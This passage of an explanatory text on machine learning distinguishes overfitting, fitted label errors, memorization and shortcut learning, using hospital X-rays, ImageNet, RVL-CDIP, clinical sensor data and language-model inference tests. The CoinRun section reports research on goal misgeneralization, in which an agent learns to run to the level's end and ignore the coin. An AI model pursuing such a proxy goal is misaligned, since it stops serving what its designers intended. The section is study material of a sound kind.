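| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, knowing the hospital gave no information about whether a patient had pneumonia, and the network's i.i.d. and Indiana scores were almost the same. As the rates diverged, the i.i.d. score rose and the Indiana score fell, so the network with the best i.i.d. score did worst in Indiana.

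The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on only one (0.725 and 0.756). The drop from 0.931 therefore mostly shows that the score at the training hospitals was inflated, not that a developer would have been better off with a single-hospital network.

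### An agent that ran past the coin

The same pattern occurs in agents that learn by trial and error. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. A program generates the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. It learned to play well on levels with the coin there.

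Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that had overfitted to its training levels would get stuck or die as soon as it met new levels. Training on more levels with the coin at the end would help with that, but the agent could not learn from them whether the reward depended on the coin or on the end of the level.

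When the coin is moved, the agent's score can look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. A score on a shifted test therefore needs to be compared with the score of a rule that uses only the shortcut.

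When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied across quite a large area in the training mazes. As with image classifiers, the number of such exceptions needed depends on the task.

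### Shifted tests that share the shortcut

A good score on shifted data is reassuring only if the shift breaks the shortcut. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, checked this for models that answer questions about a text. They compared each model's reliance on shortcuts documented in earlier research with its score on datasets commonly used as shifted tests. The datasets varied greatly in how well they reflected reliance on shortcuts, and some were worse guides than an i.i.d. test. This was partly because the training and test datasets contained the same shortcuts.

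Image benchmarks have a similar problem. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognize a class. They started with large blocks of frequencies, tried many random selections of 60% of them, and kept the selections that gave the model the lowest loss. They then repeated this with smaller blocks until, after six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained. They count a class as subject to a shortcut if the model still recognizes most of its images when all other frequencies are filtered out.

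Both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet had such classes. The frequencies mostly corresponded to textures. On shifted test sets that preserve texture, relying on these frequencies did not lower accuracy and could even raise it. On cartoons, paintings and sketches, which change the texture but keep the shape, it lowered accuracy. A developer who tested only on data that preserves texture would conclude that the model was robust. That conclusion might be correct if the model will only be used on photographs, since a cue that holds everywhere the model will be used is not a shortcut for that use.

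### Tests that separate the four phenomena

No single score can distinguish overfitting, fitted label noise, memorization and shortcut learning, but a combination of tests can. One example is the model that classifies cows and camels by background and memorizes the exceptions. Its generalization gap shows that it has fitted something particular to its training sample. Measuring accuracy by group then shows that the drop in accuracy comes from new exceptions, and swapping the backgrounds reveals that the model uses background as its cue.

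Some of the tests need care:

- Leaving out one example is informative only as an average over many training runs, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.
- Random relabelling shows what a model can memorize and how much it loses by fitting noise, not what it memorized when the labels were real.
- A swap should change the suspected cue and nothing else. If pasting a new background also blurs the animal's outline, accuracy may fall for a model that relies on shape.

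When leaving examples out takes too much computation, making small changes to the inputs may work instead. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed change to the training images of a fully trained network. Predictions flipped far more often for images the network had fitted individually than for images that agreed with the shortcut. Using the images flagged this way to rebalance Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Mislabelled images would presumably be flagged too, because a network also has to fit them individually.

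The table gives the result to expect when only one of the four is present.

| Test | Overfitting | Fitted wrong labels | Memorized correct examples | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare training and i.i.d. held-out accuracy | A gap, and another rule does better on held-out data | A gap | A gap | Often no gap |
| Train on many more i.i.d. examples | Held-out accuracy improves | The model fits the new wrong labels too | Less memorization of kinds that are no longer rare | Reliance stays the same or grows |
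| Leave out one example and retrain | Inconclusive, since a lucky pattern can survive | The model no longer gives that example its wrong label | The model no longer gives that example its correct label | No change for an example that fits the shortcut |
| Relabel some training examples at random and retrain | Held-out accuracy falls as the model fits them | The model reproduces the random labels | Shows only that the model is able to memorize | Says little about the cue |
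| Measure held-out accuracy by group | No particular link to the suspected cue | No particular link, if the noise is random | Lower for rare kinds of example | High where the cue agrees with the label, low where it disagrees |
| Swap the suspected cue in new examples | No systematic change | No systematic change | No systematic change | Answers follow the cue |

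## Label errors, data leakage and rare cues that fit more than one category

The results in the last table apply when a model has only one of the four problems, but a single learned rule can meet several of the definitions at once. This happens when wrong labels follow a visible pattern, when a random split puts recordings of one person in both the training and test sets, when a cue appears in only a handful of training examples, and when data with a shortcut also contain random label errors.

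### Wrong labels that follow a rule

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, half of them from ill patients. A marker is visible on 100 of the scans, and half of those patients are ill. Someone labeling the scans wrongly assumes the marker means illness and records all 100 as ill, so 50 healthy patients get the wrong label.

One model diagnoses every patient correctly. Another has learned the faulty rule, so it labels a patient ill whenever the scan has the marker and diagnoses everyone else correctly. The last column of the table is for a second hospital, where half of the patients are ill and the hospital puts the marker on every scan.

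| Model | Held-out scans, recorded labels | Held-out scans, correct labels | Second hospital, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect diagnosis | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Faulty rule | 100% | 95% | 50% |

A developer who sees only the first column will choose the wrong model. A random split can't prevent this, because the same mistake affects the labels in both the training and test sets.

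The second model has fitted label noise, since it reproduces all 50 wrong labels, but it hasn't memorized them. If the developer leaves out one of the 50 scans and retrains, the model still learns the rule from the other 99 marked scans and gives the missing scan its wrong label. The model hasn't overfitted either, because no other rule can beat its score of 100% on i.i.d. held-out data. The marker is a shortcut because it predicts the recorded label but carries no information about the illness. If the errors had been random, the model would have had to store 50 exceptions. Because they are systematic, it can learn them as a pattern, and more scans from the same hospital make that pattern clearer.

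*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the training and validation data contained the same errors.

Northcutt and colleagues looked for the effect in ImageNet. Their algorithm flagged validation images, and for 1,428 of these, most of the human checkers agreed on a different label. The researchers ranked 34 published networks on these 1,428 images alone. NASNet, a large network, was the best at predicting the original labels but came 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, which is much smaller, went from last to first. The researchers write that this is not overfitting in the classical sense, since none of the networks had trained on these images.

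The ranking on the full validation set hardly changed, because the 1,428 images make up only about 3% of it. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share rose to 9%. The comparison probably exaggerates the reversal, because the selection of images favours networks that make similar predictions to the algorithm's. An image was flagged when a ResNet-50's prediction differed from its label, and it counted as correctable when people chose the algorithm's suggested label. The researchers also leave open whether the large networks had learned the errors from the training labels or developers had tuned them to the errors in the validation set.

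### A benchmark with stamped pages

The case of the marked scans closely resembles a real dataset, RVL-CDIP, which is the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents by type. It contains 400,000 pages made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and the errors were systematic. For example, 84% of the letters they relabelled were really memos.

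The equivalent of the marker is an identification code that the parties to the lawsuits stamped on about 92% of the pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label, possibly because companies filed similar documents together. A classifier given only features of the codes, such as their position and first digits, labelled 69% of the pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing.

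When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of seven image models fell by 3.1 to 4.8 points. It fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages for which the reviewers could not settle on a single category, and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. Larson and Leach conclude that models use the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the content of the page doesn't support. The drop was about five times as large on the pages without a single category, but there are ten times as many other pages, so those account for about two thirds of the image models' lost accuracy.

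The next table compares four models. The first three columns of figures come from training on the original labels. The documents from elsewhere are 1,002 mostly recent pages without codes.

| Model | Test set, original labels | Test set, corrected labels | Documents from elsewhere | Documents from elsewhere, after training on corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model on word frequencies | 88.9% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
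| ResNet-50 (image only) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 66.6% | 78.1% |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 92.5% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 94.6% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

(The corrected test set leaves out the pages without a clear category, which raises most of the scores in that column.)

LayoutLMv3 scored best on the original labels partly because it reproduced many of their errors. On the 1,166 test pages with a corrected label, it predicted the original, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the correct one 15.7% of the time. The linear model predicted the wrong label 56.8% of the time and the correct one 34.6% of the time.

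Correcting the training labels raised the image models' accuracy on documents from other sources by 10.0 to 15.7 points. Erasing the codes from the training pages but keeping the wrong labels did not help, and accuracy changed by −3.4 to +0.2 points. The outside documents have no codes that could mislead a model, so the damage came from what the models had learned about the pages themselves from the wrong labels. For LayoutLMv3, almost all of the gain from correcting the labels was in one category, handwritten pages.

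To test for this kind of failure, researchers can have people relabel a sample by written criteria, then score models against both the original and new labels. To fix it, they also need to correct the training labels. Software that flags suspicious labels may miss systematic errors, because a model that has learned the faulty rule predicts the same wrong labels. On ImageNet, experts judged 16% of a sample of unflagged images to be mislabelled, more than half of them because the picture fitted two classes. Including such errors raises Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of the share of validation labels with a problem from 6% to nearly 20%.

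### Recognizing the patient instead of the disease

A random split can mislead even when the labels are correct, if the data contain many recordings of each person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with ten walking-speed measurements from each of four people. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

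Walking speed predicts the disease poorly in this example, so a model tested on a new person would be right about half the time. But if the developer splits the 40 measurements at random, each person will almost certainly appear in both the training and test data. The model can then score 100% on the test by learning which speed belongs to which person, for example that the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second was healthy in the training data.

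Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on smartphone data from 30 people, each doing six activities such as walking and sitting. When they split the data by record, the error in recognizing the activity was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30. Everyone did all six activities, so a person's identity alone could not reveal the activity. Splitting by record lowered the error because the training data included examples of the same person doing the same activities.

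They also reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or smartphones for clinical predictions, and found that 28 had split their data by record. The median reported error was 5.6% in those 28 and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers dealt with different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

A low error after a split by record doesn't prove that a classifier is recognizing people, because it might have learned the disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test to separate the two:

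1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. The labels now have nothing to do with the disease.
2. Split by record, train a classifier on the shuffled labels and measure its AUC.
3. Repeat many times, and compare the results with the AUC for the true diagnoses.

If the classifier can't recognize people, its AUC should be about 0.5 when the diagnoses are shuffled. In voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so there was little sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. In phone-tapping data from 22 people, the true diagnoses gave a higher AUC than most of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The shuffled AUCs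 fell as the number of people grew, because each person is harder to pick out in a larger group.

More recent data show the same problem. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports an AUC of 0.9996 for detecting depression from brain recordings when the data were split by segment, and 0.939 when they were split by person. The researchers also trained a classifier only to recognize the people, without using diagnoses. When they looked up the diagnosis of each person it named, the AUC per person was 1.000. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers recognized every child from movement data.

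### Which assumption the split by record breaks

The obvious explanation is that recordings of the same person aren't independent, so a random split doesn't produce an independent test set. Max Little, who reviewed the work of Saeb and colleagues before publication, disputes this in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. If each recording is made by picking one of the 22 people at random and recording that person, the recordings are i.i.d. draws from a mixture of 22 voices, and a split by record is valid. In Little's view, a split by person does break an assumption, because the voices in the test set have a different distribution from those in the training set.

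Both sides have a point, because the two splits estimate different quantities:

error on known people = P(h(x) ≠ y, given that x comes from a person in the training data)

error on new people = P(h(x) ≠ y, given that x comes from someone else)

Little's model is consistent, but its population is 22 people whose diagnoses are already known, whereas a diagnostic test is for new patients. If people are sampled at random and each contributes many recordings, recordings of the same person are dependent, and only a split by person keeps the test set independent of the training set. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, likewise argues that the intended use determines the right split. A model that will track known patients over time should be trained on their earlier recordings and tested on their later ones. Saeb and colleagues add that, in a small group, splitting by record would make it possible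 to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

Which definition applies also depends on what counts as an example. If a developer counts recordings, a person's voice is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the diagnosis on i.i.d. recordings but not for new people. If the developer counts people instead, the failure is ordinary overfitting to 22 examples, like the overfitting to a few hospitals described earlier. It is also memorization, but of whole people rather than single recordings. Leaving one recording out of training changes little, because dozens from the same person remain, while leaving out all of them removes the stored answer.

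Splitting by person exposes the problem but does not by itself produce a better model. Little notes that other confounds remain. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can score well by detecting age. With few participants, the training data may also lack patterns that the model needs for the people in the test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in their own data and recommend recruiting more people, which also makes it harder for a model to rely on recognizing them.

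### Near-duplicates

Copies of the same item can leak answers in the same way. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. They searched for similar images, then compared the details and text of each candidate pair. This method missed about one in six pairs in a hand-checked sample, so the true share is probably higher. Many of the pairs are copies of one form with different entries. The validation set has almost the same share, 35.4%, so another random split of the data would not help.

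Pages without a duplicate might be harder to classify, so Larson and Leach tested models that had never trained on the benchmark. For the six they tested on full pages or with a specialized text classifier, removing the duplicated pages changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, while models trained on the original labels lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. Removing the copies or keeping each group of them on one side of the split prevents the leakage. Whether two filled-in copies of one form count as leakage depends on the use, since an office that keeps receiving the same form benefits from a model trained on it.

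### Cues in a handful of examples

The shortcuts discussed so far were common in the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how rare a cue can be before a network ignores it. They took three image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, chose a class, and added a fixed pattern to a few of its images. The pattern was either a small shape or random noise of varying strength spread over the whole image. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points.

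With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images clearly increased this count on all three datasets. Small shapes had weaker effects. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On MNIST, for example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%. But when the researchers added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy began to drop further once about 10 to 100 training images contained it. They also found the effect with natural cues, such as an autumn setting that appeared in training with only one kind of object. Ten such photographs significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials.

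Language models can pick up rare cues too. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 points on test reviews where the name pointed to the wrong answer. At 1%, the model got all of those test reviews wrong. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those had the expected label.

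A rare cue is harder to classify as memorization or a shortcut. Yang and colleagues call it "partial memorization" because the network stores only part of an example. By Feldman's score, an ordinary handwritten zero with a small square added in the corner may not count as memorized, because a network trained without that image would probably still recognize the zero. But the network's response to other images with a square does depend on that image, which Feldman and Zhang would call influence.

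The network does the same thing when its training set contains only one Highland cow and it learns from that image that cows can have long brown hair. This is useful to learn because Highland cows really do have such hair. The square is an accident if it appeared on three zeros by chance, and a shortcut if the source of the data puts it only on zeros. Three images are too few to tell which it is, but a larger sample from the same source could be enough.

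Held-out accuracy is of almost no use for finding such a cue. If three in 60,000 images contain the pattern, a test set of 10,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing one, and if the source adds the pattern only to zeros, the network will classify that image correctly. The direct test is to add the cue to images from other classes, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Yang and colleagues found that a rare pattern in an image also made it easier for an outsider with access to a network's outputs to tell that the image had been in the training set.

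Regularization affects rare cues and common shortcuts differently. A penalty on squared weights can increase reliance on a common shortcut, but it tends to suppress a cue that helps with only three examples, much as it suppresses adjustments for single wrong labels. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, this penalty and random noise added to the inputs both reduced the cue's effect with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither removed it completely. Differential privacy would provably limit the effect but reduce accuracy more. In GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut to a few components that responded to the actors' names. Switching these off greatly weakened the shortcut and changed the model's other behaviour very little.

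### Random label errors together with a shortcut

Random label errors can't become a shortcut, because they share no feature. But fitting them can change how a model performs on shifted data. Models with higher i.i.d. accuracy usually do better on shifted data, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can reverse this relation.

Their first experiment used coloured digits, labelled by whether the digit was below five. Colour was correlated with the label, and the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random. They trained networks of different widths until the networks fitted every training label, then tested them on data in which colour had a weaker link to the label. Networks with better i.i.d. accuracy also had better accuracy on the shifted data when few labels were flipped, but worse accuracy on it when many were.

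The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site and more than 400 networks. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world matched the kind of site in a fixed way, so the networks could use region as a shortcut. The shifted test images came from a later period and lacked this artificial link. In some runs, the researchers also added label noise with a probability of 50%.

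| Training data and fit | Relation between i.i.d. and shifted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Region linked to label, no added errors, every label fitted | Positive |
| Region linked to label, 50% label noise, every label fitted | Negative |
| Region linked to label, 50% label noise, not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker |
| Region not linked to label, 50% label noise | Almost none |

The networks in the third row stopped training early, had stronger regularization or were narrower. In these data, the reversal occurred only when the shortcut, the wrong labels and a complete fit were all present.

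To explain this, Sanyal and colleagues divide the input into core features and nuisance features (those irrelevant to the correct label). Core features can't help a model fit a wrong label, so the model has to put weight on nuisance features. On i.i.d. data these weights may do little harm, as in benign overfitting, because their contributions mostly cancel out. If a shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction, the contributions add up. A shortcut can make this worse, because a model that relies on the region for most images needs the core features less and may treat them as further nuisance features.

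They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the simplest case, the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights of equal size w. The shift moves each feature by γ on average in the direction that lowers the score, with random variation σ. For an input whose score before the shift is at most C,

probability that the shift changes the answer ≥ 1 − exp(−k(γ − C/(wk))² / (2σ²))

The bound applies when γ is larger than C/(wk). For example, if C is five times w, γ is 0.25 and σ is 1, the probability is at least 43% with 50 nuisance features, 86% with 100 and 99% with 200.

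The result depends heavily on the direction of the shift. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues looked at the trained weights and then moved each nuisance feature against them. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the negative relation weakened and gradually became positive. The effects of a shift in a random direction would mostly cancel out, as in the analysis by Miller and colleagues. The theorem therefore shows how wrong labels can make a model fragile, but not that most shifts will expose that fragility. The experiments with digits and satellite images are better evidence on that point, since nobody chose those shifts to suit a particular network.

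In a simulation with one core feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, a larger training set raised i.i.d. accuracy but lowered accuracy under distribution shift. The number of wrong labels grew from 60 in 300 examples to 600 in 3,000, and the classifier put weight on more nuisance features to fit them. With correct labels, more data raised both accuracies. A stronger penalty improved both accuracies, but with noisy labels, larger training sets still led to lower accuracy under the shift at every penalty strength tested.

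This failure is fitted label noise, and the shortcut helps determine how much harm it does under a shift. Comparing fully fitted and early-stopped models on labelled shifted data can reveal it, which an i.i.d. test can't do because the models that score best may be the worst affected. Stopping early or using a stronger penalty can restore the positive relation between i.i.d. and shifted accuracy, making i.i.d. accuracy useful again for ranking models, but the network may still rely on the region. Correcting the labels means the network no longer has to store errors.

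Other research is mixed on how much this matters in practice. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also found that label noise makes ordinary training more dependent on spurious correlations when data are limited. Methods designed for shifted data resisted the noise better in their synthetic experiments, but were not necessarily more accurate than ordinary training on real benchmarks. Qiao and Low suspect the failure may be less pronounced in real data. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites both papers among attempts to study noisy labels and distribution shift together.

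The RVL-CDIP benchmark, which contains unintentional label errors, provides a partial check. LayoutLMv3 beat its predecessor LayoutLM by 1.4 points on the original test set but scored 83.7% on documents from other sources, compared with LayoutLM's 91.0%. After training on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 was slightly ahead on both sets. Here too, the wrong labels reversed the order of the two models on new documents, though the mechanism may be different because these errors are systematic.

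## Memorized answers or shortcuts in large language models

The usual test for memorization is to retrain a model with one example left out, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Many developers also keep their training text secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether it included a test question. A high score may come from memory, a shortcut, general knowledge or the reasoning the test's designers intended. Experiments with newly written questions suggest that shortcuts, more than memorized answers, explain why models still do well on a popular language test when all its nouns are removed. Memorized answers probably explain part of why a model improved at mathematics after training on random rewards.

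### Four routes to a right answer

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise is "The council approved the bridge in March" and the hypothesis is "The council never approved a bridge". A model could answer "contradiction" for any of these reasons:

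- It recalls this pair and its label from its training text.
- It uses a surface cue. People who write contradictions for such datasets often add a negation, so the word "never" suggests the answer by itself.
- It has read about the bridge elsewhere and knows that the hypothesis is false.
- It compares the two sentences, as intended.

Contamination occurs when test items appear in the training text. It resembles leakage through a random split, except that the training set may be a large part of the public internet. Searching for exact copies can miss contamination. Gan and colleagues describe work by Shilov and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can memorize by combining partly overlapping texts.

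The table gives what to expect if a model relied on only one of the four.

| Explanation | New items in the same style | New items without the cue | Old items without the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Fails | Fails | Works if the hypothesis is enough to bring back the label |
| Surface cue | Works | Fails | Works |
| Background knowledge | Works if the model knows the facts | Works if the model knows the facts | Works if the model knows the facts |
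| Intended reasoning | Works | Works | Fails |

### Judging sentences without their nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on natural language inference (NLI) items with words removed. In earlier studies, smaller models had kept much of their accuracy when all nouns were removed, although people found many of the resulting items hard or impossible to judge. Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, while the other seven models answered directly. The comparison also included RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained specifically for the task.

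The items came from two datasets, MNLI (called MultiNLI in earlier sections) and ANLI. MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models may well have seen it. The people who wrote ANLI's items were trying to fool strong models, so it has fewer cues to exploit.

The models differ in accuracy on complete items, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

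R = 100 × (accuracy with words removed − c) / (accuracy on complete items − c)

Here c is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third when there are three labels. For example, OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on complete MNLI items and 73.3% on items without their nouns. It therefore kept 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70%.

Removing words also makes some models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 52% of complete items. Where the models' scores for each answer were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek's share on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

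| Model | Kept without nouns, MNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept a much larger share on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). The two OLMo models, which differ in size but learned from the same text, kept almost the same share on MNLI, so size mattered little. RoBERTa's result is a first hint against recall as the explanation, because RoBERTa learned the task from MNLI's training items, not its test items.

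Grok 4.7 kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and the results are not corrected for any preference the model has for a particular answer.

### Whether the models had seen the items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in several ways:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. It succeeded on 43–70% of items with two sentences, which looked like strong evidence of memorization until they noticed that the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. Without such words, the rate was 23–35%, and it was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.
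- They measured how probable each item's least likely words were to a model, since text that a model has seen tends to surprise it less. For OLMo 3 32B, the most familiar items were in the first two of ANLI's three parts.
- They searched the public training text of OLMo 2, an earlier version of the model, for sequences of 13 words or word parts. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from those two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses almost never appeared.

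ANLI takes many premises from Wikipedia, which explains why they were familiar to the models. But models kept less of their performance on ANLI when nouns were missing, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity helped them cope.

The researchers also compared items whose premises were in the training text with items whose premises weren't. They made 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of removal. Only seven showed a clear difference, and about four would be expected to by chance. The seven differences didn't all go in the same direction. These comparisons only test the effect of having seen the premise, not the whole item with its label. Too few hypotheses turned up in the training text for a similar comparison.

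To test for shortcuts, a simple classifier was trained on hypotheses alone. The 54.3% of MNLI items it labelled correctly were classed as easy, and the rest as hard. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed.

The pattern reversed when they kept only nouns and verbs. This removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI, and the three open models that had done best without nouns now lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items. Similarly, putting back the adverbs, which include "not" and "never", raised the share that the four open models kept by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI. Putting back the adjectives helped on both.

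The evidence from MNLI is mixed. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o's performance fell more on easy items than on hard ones, and several other models showed no reliable difference between the two.

### Items that no model could have seen

All these comparisons use old items, which a model may have seen in some form that the checks missed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new ones. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answer. The researchers dropped any item with a disagreement or a reported problem, which left 368 items. Of these, 168 were in MNLI's style, 148 were in the style that avoided known cues,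 and 52 were pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

This test is decisive because no model has seen either style, so recall can't produce a difference between them. Any difference has to come from how the items are written.

| Model | Without nouns, MNLI style | Without nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
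| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

(The figures are shares of above-chance performance, as before.)

When only the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, and about as much as on MNLI itself. When only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Recall can't explain the MNLI-style advantage or its reversal. A general difference in difficulty between the two styles can't easily explain the reversal either, because it should favour the same style in both cases.

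The size of the effect is less certain. DeepSeek's advantage without nouns was only 4 points. All the models answered the same few hundred items, so their agreement could reflect some peculiarity of those items. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had a label from only one volunteer, none of whom was a native English speaker. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list further limits, including that they used one prompt per task and searched OLMo 2's training text instead of OLMo 3's. They also can't rule out that the models with undisclosed training data had memorized parts of MNLI. Their new items show that cues are enough to produce the pattern, but recall may still have contributed on the old items.

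### Using a cue without needing it

A model that uses cues when the nouns are missing may not depend on them when it can read the whole sentence. On complete cue-free items, all eight models scored 93–98%, so they can judge the sentences without the usual cues. On complete items in MNLI's style, they scored 1 to 5 points higher. Some of that difference may come from the cues, and some from the items being easier in other ways.

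Removing words from a sentence takes away the information a model is meant to use and tests how well it can answer from what remains. This can show that the remaining words contain a usable cue, just as the background of a photo can help a classifier identify a bird. Testing whether a model uses the cue over the intended information would require complete sentences in which the cue points to the wrong label, like bird photos with swapped backgrounds.

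A model can also answer correctly without the evidence for a reason unrelated to cues. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with passages that support the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words from the passages of 1,519 yes/no questions but left the questions unchanged. Even with no passage, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the wording of the questions wasn't giving the answers away. Keeping only the nouns and verbs of the passages also lowered performance only a little, unlike on MNLI.

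The most likely explanation is that the models used facts about biology rather than memorized test questions. Both would come from training text, but only a fact, such as a drug's effect, helps a model answer other questions.

### Gains from random rewards

Memorization is a more plausible explanation in mathematics. Many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct check with worse ones and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

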